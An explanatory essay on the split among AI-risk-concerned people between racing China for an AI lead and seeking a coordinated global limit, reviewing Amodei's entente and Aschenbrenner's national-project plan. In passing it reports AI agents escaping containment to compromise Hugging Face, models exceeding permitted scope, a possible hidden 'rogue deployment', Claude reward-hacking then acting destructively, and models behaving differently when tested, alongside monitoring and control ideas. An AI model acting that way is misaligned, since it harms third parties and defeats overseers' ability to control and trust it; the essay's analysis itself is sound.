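# Racing China or coordinating globally: the division among people worried about AI risk

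## The shared worry and the two strategies

People who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic disagree about how to deal with China. Some want the United States and other democracies to build the most powerful systems first and use their lead to make those systems safe. Others think that a race ends in disaster whoever wins, and that the major powers, including China, therefore have to limit the technology together.

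Both groups share the same fear, as do many of the people who build AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* collected several statements of it in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, objects that such percentages are personal guesses over a more or less arbitrary period, and that the leaders of these companies have competitive, financial and political interests in what they say. The objection to the number is fair, but Hubinger's remark about the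 missing plan carries more weight because it describes work that Hubinger leads.

### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. In a small example OpenAI published with its GPT-6 Astra model, staff gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, while Astra never did. So developers can sometimes remove a particular unwanted behavior. But OpenAI designed this test after the behavior had already caused trouble, and it is much less clear how anyone would test a system that understands the test better than the people running it.

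Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could still respond, and paused part of its frontier development, so the incident was a warning about loss of control rather than a case of it. Earlier that year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined the most capable internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

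Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A superintelligence would be roughly that capable in almost every subject, and AI does not yet have that range. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

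Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, which speeds up progress. Anthropic is the best-studied case, since it gave METR access to internal data on its own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the findings. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the capabilities of Anthropic's models grew about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months, and AI doing research is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, then estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If each had contributed half, and total growth doubles while compute keeps growing as before,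 algorithms must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and in a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore speed up four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises Cotra's rough guess to as much as ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

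These numbers are uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range around METR's estimated doubling at roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With the same even split, the squaring step gives a labour speed-up of about 2.6 times at the low end, compared with nine times for a doubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot narrow the range much.

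Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI, which in practice means advanced chips and the data centres that house them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

### Where the United States and China stand

The lead is the time, in months, that the second-placed developer or country would need to reach the leader's present capability. Analysts usually estimate it by taking a Chinese model's test scores and finding how long ago an American model first scored as well. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found a lag of about eight months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has been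 American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

In July 2026, the United States briefly seemed to have lost its AI lead over China. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world shortly after its release. By mid-September it ranked ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

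Harder tests had shown a wider gap from the start. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On a second benchmark of 41 real software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and they describe the results as preliminary. Cyberattack is only one skill, and the gap there has been closing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two leading Chinese models that anyone can download four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six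 to ten months for such models through most of 2025.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, gives the difference in performance as about 3%, the lowest on record. Even a small percentage gap can represent a fair amount of time. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so a seven-month lag would be about eight points, or 5 to 6% of the 147 that OpenAI's o3 model scored in April 2025.

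Looking backwards can also mislead, because what matters is how long the follower will need from now on. The autumn reports differ on that. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, described Chinese developers catching up in September by using less compute more efficiently. US agencies had accused six of them of distillation, or training on American models' output, though analysts did not think this was the whole explanation. Two months later the outlook was worse for China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that better defences against distillation helped to delay the next flagship model from Z.AI (another name for Zhipu). They also say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its access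 to overseas computing power, which a US rule has restricted since 19 November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

Most of this evidence fits an American lead of roughly four to nine months, at least for models that the public can use. These comparisons miss the stronger models that the leading companies keep in-house. The lead is also one country's over another, and Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, so neither company can count on having those months to itself.

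Meanwhile, frontier models are improving quickly. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that AI can complete, based on how long the task takes human testers. It has been doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, and it is still unclear whether progress on work that a computer can check will carry over to work that it can't.

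### Two strategies

The first strategy is for a coalition of democracies to build a lead in AI, deny its rivals the most important inputs, above all advanced chips, and then bargain from strength. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promoted a version of this called "entente". Its supporters reason that somebody is going to build superintelligence, so it should be someone careful and accountable. They also argue that a developer who is well ahead can slow down at the dangerous moment without being overtaken, while one in a close race cannot. Some would go further and have a government run the project.

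The other strategy is a joint limit, in which the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence until there is good reason to think it can be done safely, and find ways to check on each other. Supporters think that no one now knows how to control a superintelligence and that no one will learn in time under the pressure of a race, which is why the physicist Max Tegmark calls it a "suicide race". If they are right, it matters little which country builds one first. Supporters need not oppose AI in general. Tegmark expects binding safety standards to leave room for powerful tools that people can control, including ones that bring economic or military advantage.

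In 2025 Tegmark described the AI safety community as splitting into two camps along roughly these lines. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think capitalism, weak regulation, China or some mixture of these makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B says "don't race", because the result would be uncontrollable or would bring tyranny, disempowerment or extinction. Tegmark added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, and Camp B binding rules like those for medicines. Members of both camps, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The camps split over a 2025 statement against superintelligence. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign it, and none did.

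Tegmark belongs to Camp B, and people whom he would place in Camp A may reject his account of them. Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, which would be odd if they believed in racing. Tegmark could answer that lobbying is better evidence of their views than essays are. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Still, Tegmark's description of Camp A combines a forecast that superintelligence is coming regardless, a preference about who builds it, and a preference for voluntary rules. A person can easily hold one of these views without the others, for example by wanting both an American lead and strict laws at home.

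Another, more prominent argument for beating China doesn't depend on whether anyone can control the systems. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Bessent treats the lead as the goal, whereas a supporter of the entente who fears loss of control wants it to provide time to work on safety, and would consider it a failure if nobody ever used that time. The two will often support the same chip restrictions but disagree about whether to slow down.

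### Four beliefs that divide the two sides

People who fear loss of control choose a strategy mostly based on their beliefs about how hard alignment is, how bad an authoritarian victory would be, whether China would accept limits, and whether anyone could verify compliance.

How much a lead helps depends on how hard alignment is. If a few months of concentrated work at the end would be enough, a lead of four to nine months might provide enough time. If the work needs ten years, the runner-up catches up long before it is done, and the leader has to choose between going ahead unsafely and being overtaken.

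People who expect a Chinese superintelligence to mean permanent dictatorship may accept a sizeable risk of catastrophe to prevent it. But the Chinese government could impose that dictatorship only if it controlled the superintelligence, so the more someone doubts that alignment will work, the less it matters to them which country builds it first. Some in Camp B also distrust any winner, since a superintelligence that obeys its owners would give a handful of people in Washington or San Francisco enormous power as well.

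Bessent flatly rejects the idea that China would show restraint. China's leaders say they want to accelerate AI and become self-reliant in it, but also that the world needs to control the risks and set up a global framework for governing it. Supporters of either strategy can cite these statements. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned of the dangers of AI, but he was mainly concerned with hostile forces using it against China's political system, along with cyberattacks and data leaks. A government very worried about those dangers could still want the most powerful model for itself.

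Even if both governments wanted a limit, each would hesitate to sign one that the other could secretly break, so a person's view of verification tends to influence their view of what China would accept. Supporters of a limit place much of their hope for verification in compute, because large numbers of advanced chips are hard to make and hard to hide. The efficiency gains that Osmonbekov reports weaken this approach, because as developers get more capability out of each chip, inspectors who count chips learn less about what a data centre can produce.

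## The entente: a lead for democracies

In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei offers the entente as a "current guess" at how democracies could keep the upper hand. Amodei credits the name, in a footnote, to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reports that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

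The coalition begins by securing its supply chain, scaling up its AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It then uses AI to build military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share of AI's benefits for any country that supports the coalition's efforts to promote democracy, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. If all goes well, the result is an "eternal 1991", with democracies as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union fell.

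### How the strategy changed

In the 2024 version, the lead is meant to protect democracies from autocracies and give democracies the power to set terms. Amodei does not list slowing down for safety among its uses. By February 2025 he had added that use, telling ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology, that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making its systems safe. He also said the plan might be futile.

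Amodei made this buffer central to *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He argued that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would let democracies build powerful AI more carefully and still win comfortably. In 2024 he had expected recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, to matter less than people might imagine. By 2026 he thought models might be only one or two years from building their successors on their own, in which case the leader could pull away and become very hard to catch. He was also warier of the winners, ranking democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the actors who might use AI to seize power, and AI companies fourth.

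Five months later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recast the entente as a standing alliance with rules of membership. Members would share chips, coordinate their safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits, defend one another, reject AI-powered repression at home and cooperate on job losses. The plan no longer includes scaling quickly. Countries that are not natural allies may join if they meet the standards, and Amodei would like the whole world to join eventually. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* stresses that members still share a supply chain and keep adversaries out of it. In September Amodei urged more caution, calling for American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China.

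### The argument in six premises

Taken together, the essays and interviews make an argument with six premises:

1. Powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. It will decide who holds military and political power.
3. Authoritarian control of it would be grave and perhaps permanent.
4. Democracies can get a lead and keep it.
5. A lead gives them time to work on safety.
6. They can solve alignment within that time.

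Someone who worries only about China, as Bessent seems to, can stop after the fourth. People who fear loss of control also need the last two, because otherwise they would be helping their own side lose control first. The whole list depends on the belief that no agreement could do the same job. Amodei writes that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to enforce a deal with them.

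### How soon and how decisive

Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January 2026 he thought it could be one or two years away and was very probably no more than a few years away. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027 below 10%, although he worries more than Amodei about loss of control.

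Amodei's shorter-term forecasts have held up fairly well. In early 2025, he predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the following January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, although few companies are as keen on AI as Anthropic. When powerful AI arrives matters partly because of chips. At the Council event, Amodei put Huawei, China's main chip producer, about four years behind Nvidia and expected the gap to close over ten or twenty years. If powerful AI took that long to arrive, the coalition might no longer have a chip advantage.

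Amodei argues mostly by analogy about military power. He suggests that a country without powerful AI, or even one three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A government with 100 million AI geniuses could assign ten million each to strategy, drone production and weapons research.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the leader is supposed to lead in. One country may have the best model while another has better robots, more factories or more success in putting AI to use. Drones need minerals, energy, engineers and supply lines, which a country does not gain by having a model with high test scores. This is a good objection to treating a leaderboard as a measure of national power. It is weaker against Amodei's scenario, because AI also speeds up the design of robots and weapons there, and because cyberattacks need few factories.

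The size of the gap is a bigger problem. The three-year gap in Amodei's comparison is four times the top of the present range of four to nine months. If capabilities grew twice as fast, a nine-month lead would contain as much progress as eighteen months does now, which is still only half of that gap.

A weaker country could also rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but Amodei is not sure this would work. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones. He admits that all of this may be infeasible, but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. So the second premise is best read as a serious possibility, which is enough to justify defensive preparations but doesn't show that a small lead would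 be decisive.

### Permanent authoritarianism

The argument about dictatorship is that rulers need soldiers, police and officials to carry out repression, and AI could remove the limits on what those people will do. Armed drones would follow orders that soldiers might refuse. Surveillance systems could read all of a country's communications, list everyone who disagrees with the government and find opposition before it organised. Personalised propaganda could work on each citizen for years. A population without powerful AI of its own would have little chance of overthrowing such a government, which is why Amodei thinks the result could be permanent. If that government also had the best AI in the world, it might impose the same system on other countries.

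China worries Amodei most because it combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and a surveillance state, which it has used to repress the Uyghurs. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that he has confused autocratic states with aggressive ones. It argues that you can't predict whether a government will attack others from how it treats its own people, and it considers the United States much more aggressive than China. Mowshowitz also names the United States as the country most likely to use AI to impose its will abroad. Amodei could reply by pointing to Taiwan, which he describes as a democracy already under cyberattack. He could also say that permanent tyranny over China's population would be terrible even if it never spread.

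But a lead does not obviously prevent AI-enabled totalitarianism within China, which Amodei thinks may be the default outcome there. He also warns that several evenly matched AI powers could each repress their own people indefinitely. A coalition that was merely ahead would protect its members, but to help people inside China it would have to keep the technology from their government permanently, or force or persuade that government to change.

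*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that a handful of people, or even one, could also use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and the head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems. Amodei largely agrees. He wants to prohibit domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he fears having too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army. Democracies at least start with courts, elections and a press that can object, though Amodei notes that some of their safeguards are already eroding. The danger of permanent dictatorship is therefore a strong reason to restrain whoever gets powerful AI, and it favours an American victory only to the extent that those restraints hold.

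### Getting a lead and spending it

The coalition's main advantage is in computing power. Anthropic argues in a paper on the US and China in 2028 that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mostly need to avoid squandering it. Amodei thinks chip restrictions could hold China back for a few years at most, because after that it will make its own chips. So far, a lead of several years in chips has produced a lead of only months in models. Tighter controls might widen the lead in models. On present evidence, though, democracies can get a lead fairly easily but would find it much harder to get one as long as Amodei's example assumes.

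A close race gives each developer a reason to cut safety testing short. Suppose two developers are a few weeks apart, and each could spend three more months testing its next model. A developer that tests has to delay its release and loses first place if the other goes ahead, while everyone benefits if the testing prevents a disaster. Each can see that the other has the same temptation, so both are likely to cut the testing short, even if both would prefer that everyone tested. A developer two years ahead could take the three months and still be first.

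Amodei gives an example of this from his own industry. Anthropic runs filters that stop its models from helping to make biological weapons, and on some models these account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. A competitor can save that money by leaving them out. Anthropic also held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race started anyway. Amodei says the delay had real commercial consequences.

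The competitor in that story was American, so chip restrictions on China would have made no difference. A national lead gives companies time for safety work only if something stops those in the leading country from racing one another. Amodei's answer is a common legal framework. In June he proposed that outside evaluators test the most powerful models for dangers in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that the government be able to block a model's deployment if the risk is unacceptable. This would reduce the reward for rushing. It would do less about the systems that companies use internally before release. METR thinks that agents used this way could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in early 2026.

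The coalition can also lengthen its lead by slowing China down, by denying it chips, or by scaling quickly, which was part of the 2024 plan but brings the dangerous systems closer. Only denying chips clearly adds time for safety. Amodei acknowledges that building carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead.

In the ChinaTalk example, the United States uses up a quarter of a two-year lead and keeps eighteen months. A quarter of the average seven-month lead is less than two months. The United States could use a larger share, but it would then have to know quite precisely how far behind China was, and it could lose the lead if it misjudged the gap.

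### Whether alignment fits into the time

Amodei thinks the odds of overcoming AI's risks are good if people act decisively and carefully. He rejects the theory that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because it depends on models single-mindedly pursuing one goal. He says Anthropic's research shows that models instead pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training selects among them. Developers can therefore try to shape a model's character with a written constitution of values, then look inside the model to check whether the training worked. One of Anthropic's aims for 2026 was to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution.

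His own evidence is mixed. In one experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently decided that it was a bad person, and then did other destructive things. The researchers solved the problem by changing the instructions to permit the cheating. This is encouraging because the fix was simple once they understood what was wrong. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell when it was being tested, and another model became more misaligned when researchers altered its internal state so that it believed it was not being tested. Developers' tests may therefore fail to reveal the next problem before it causes harm.

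Mowshowitz replies that the serious case for worry never depended on AI having a single goal. Power is useful for almost any set of aims, and the psychological complexity of today's models may disappear as they become more capable. He also thinks Amodei's account ends too early, because a country of geniuses would immediately start building something smarter than itself. If so, the buffer has to be long enough to align a series of systems, each harder to check than the last, and the later ones may arrive within months.

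The last premise is the weakest, because even if alignment will probably be solved eventually, the coalition has to solve it in whatever part of its lead it is willing to give up. Hubinger, Amodei's colleague, sees no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

### If alignment proves very hard

Even if alignment needs far more time than any lead could provide, powerful AI may be close, and democracies may be able to reach it first. Its arrival would still determine who holds power, though that might be the AI itself. The coalition's lead would give it some time, but not enough to solve alignment.

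The fear of permanent dictatorship would also be much weaker, since a dictator needs AI that obeys. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control but assuming, when he turns to China, that it will remain an obedient instrument of the state. But Amodei covers both cases in a passage that Bauschard quotes from *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that if the projects avoid those risks, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. His position is consistent, but it assumes that the American companies' precautions work. If nobody can align these systems, careful companies will lose control of them too, perhaps a little later.

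This change of view would rule out the plan to finish first, but chip restrictions could survive it, because slowing one of the racers might still be useful to someone who wanted everyone to stop. Amodei leaves some room for changing course. At the Council event he said that strong evidence of imminent loss of control might make more collaboration with China possible, and in June he wrote that the most powerful systems might soon need much stricter rules. But such evidence could arrive after the coalition has spent years treating China as the adversary.

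### How the entente looks from Beijing

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look aggressive to another, which arms itself in response and leaves both less safe. Current Affairs faults Amodei for ignoring this, and says the word "entente" recalls the alliances that turned a local crisis into the First World War. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. A large lead could therefore make China think it had little time left to act. A conflict over Taiwan would endanger the entente too, since nearly all of the most advanced AI chips come from there. Asked in early 2025 what could halt AI progress, Amodei listed a military conflict in Taiwan first.

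Supporters can reply that China is already building AI as fast as it can, so American restraint would not end the competition and might only leave democracies weaker. They can add that the coalition does not want to conquer China, and offers it the same benefits as everyone else if it stops competing. Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He supports the chip restrictions but argues that an aggressively adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely.

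These replies would be stronger if the entente's aims were purely defensive. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he raises the possibility that autocracy will be unacceptable as a form of government once powerful AI exists. China's leaders could understand these aims correctly and still feel threatened. To accept the bargain, they would also have to trust a coalition that could defeat them and that they could not force to keep its word. If Amodei cannot rely on nuclear weapons to protect democracies from a Chinese lead, Chinese leaders have the same reason to doubt that theirs would protect them from an American one. The lead therefore has a drawback that grows with its size, though this doesn't show that China would reciprocate restraint.

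### Countries outside the coalition

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes Amodei's call for binding tests but thinks the international half of the proposal is too narrow. An engineered disease or an AI system out of control would harm countries inside and outside the coalition. Inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition does not trust, and governments are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Developing countries, many of them badly exposed to biological and cyber threats, appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits. Ryan would start a United Nations process on verification and give a body with wider membership the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

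A universal body can also struggle to reach agreement. Ryan acknowledges that negotiations on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. A small group of allies could agree on common tests much sooner and admit others later, as Amodei proposes. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he makes a partial exception for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want a massive bioterrorist attack.

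Ryan's preferred precedent, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, partly supports each of them. Like the entente's, it was an unequal bargain: most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, while five kept their arsenals. But the Soviet Union helped to write it. The United States could not have first denied its main rival the technology and then presented the terms, because by 1968 the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for nearly twenty years.

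## A national project that wins first and then stops others

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to get decisively ahead of China in AI and only then set the terms on which everyone else gives up the technology, something it could not do with nuclear weapons. He published the plan in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such an effort, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

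### Aschenbrenner's plan

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028 and that superintelligence will follow by 2030. He presents this mainly as a forecast. He thinks that once officials understand what the companies are building, they will not leave it to start-ups, whether or not the government would do it well. He expects the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be nationalised outright. Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

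Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would justify the project. In *Lock Down the Labs* he complains that AI companies compare their security with other start-ups' when they should compare it with that of national defence projects. A spy who stole a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, would have a working copy of the superintelligence. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep out a determined state, so he wants strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and government guards at the data centres. He also objects to letting a chief executive command the most powerful weapon in the world.

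A merged project would have no American competitor, which would remove one of the entente's main difficulties. Both plans include a coalition of democracies. Aschenbrenner models his on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their atomic research and promised not to use the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The plans differ most in how they end. Amodei's alliance grows by admitting countries that meet its standards, while Aschenbrenner wants countries outside the coalition to give up building superintelligence.

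He hopes for a lead of about two years. With only two months, he writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the United States would have no margin for safety and would rush through recursive self-improvement. With two years it could "cash in" part of the lead, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical point or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. If they stopped their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules, they would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in their affairs. He expects American power to enforce the arrangement if necessary.

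Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty before that point because he thinks cheating would bring too great an advantage. In the arms control of the 1980s, each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more would have gained little, but if both had disarmed completely, a few bombs would have given a cheat an enormous advantage. He thinks AI is like the second case, since a few months of secret work could be decisive. A ban after an American victory would be more stable, on this view, because the enforcer would still have its superintelligence and a cheat would start from far behind.

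### Winning first and keeping control

Enforced nonproliferation requires a national project to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, turn it into decisive power, detect other projects, stop them, and decide when to lift the ban on them.

The first step requires an American lead that survives Chinese construction and spying. Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expects China to steal American algorithms unless the labs become much more secure. The current lead of roughly four to nine months might be enough to finish first, but it is much less than the two years he wants for finishing safely.

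The second step is alignment. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner accepts that the usual method, in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the good ones, will fail for superintelligence, because nobody could check, for example, a million lines of code in a programming language the model had just invented. He proposes that researchers first align systems somewhat smarter than themselves, then have millions of copies of those systems work on aligning much smarter successors. For the first stage, researchers could use AI assistants to point out suspicious passages, study whether honesty learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones, and build lie detectors that read a model's internal state. Throughout both stages, they would keep the models on computers cut off from outside networks and use trusted models to monitor the others.

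He thinks the first stage has a reasonable chance of working. The second worries him much more, because AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year, and researchers would depend on the AI systems' own reports that nothing was wrong. He calls himself an optimist about the technical problem, but also says "we're counting way too much on luck".

The remaining steps depend on this one, because the winner could not enforce the ban with a superintelligence it did not control. Losing control of that system would also be the disaster that the ban was supposed to prevent. The ban could not provide time to align the first superintelligence, since the winner could not impose it until that system was working. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore has to solve alignment before the lead runs out, just as the entente does. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Isn't it smarter to rush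 ahead* argues that it can't, because problems like this normally take a lot of trial and error to solve, and this one leaves no room for error.

Perhaps the project would not need to align anything so powerful. If the somewhat-superhuman systems from Aschenbrenner's first stage were enough to stop other projects, the winner could halt there, impose the ban and take decades to work out how to align more powerful ones. He suggests that early superintelligences might be decisive before anyone deployed them widely, for example by hacking older military systems. This is the most promising version of the plan for someone who thinks alignment is very hard. But the project would still have to align those first systems before the ban began. It would also have to stop improving its AI while a rival a few months behind was still catching up, and rely on systems that nobody had used in a war to confront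 another nuclear power.

### From superintelligence to a ban

Aschenbrenner illustrates decisive power with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two to three years would match the gap in the Gulf War. A seven-month lead, the recent average gap between American and Chinese models, would equal about six years of progress, a considerable but much smaller advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be decisive if AI improved even faster.

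The project would also have to use the same lead both to align its AI and to gain a military advantage. If it paused for six months to work on alignment while China kept going, a two-year lead would shrink from 20 years of military progress to 15. The country would then have to build the weapons it had designed and learn to use them well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that Britain introduced tanks in the First World War, but Germany made better use of them in the Second. How quickly a country could build a new missile defence, for example, may still depend on the factories it already has.

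Other projects should be fairly easy to find at first, because they need enormous data centres that satellites can see, but more efficient algorithms will let later projects use smaller sites. The enforcer's own superintelligence might help. Aschenbrenner wants it to watch for dangerous systems that escape from careless projects abroad and to shut them down.

Stopping China by force would be possible only if superintelligence had first made China's nuclear weapons useless. Aschenbrenner is more confident than Amodei that it could, and imagines millions of mouse-sized drones sabotaging missiles before launch. Offering China a deal would avoid the fighting, but it raises the same problem of trust as the entente's bargain. Aschenbrenner is relying on Chinese leaders having no better option by then, which might be the case.

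He says much less about when the ban would end. He expects private companies to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over, as they did with nuclear energy and jet aircraft, but he gives no test for when another country would be allowed to build its own superintelligence. If alignment became reliable, the safety reason for the ban would disappear, but the winner would still benefit from keeping it.

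### The nuclear precedent

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States followed this path with nuclear weapons, using its military power to back the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He calls this the only approach shown to work.

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until August 1949. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. It would inspect every country, and no member of the Security Council could veto punishing a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto, and the Baruch Plan failed. Three years later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. American intelligence had expected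 the test around 1953.

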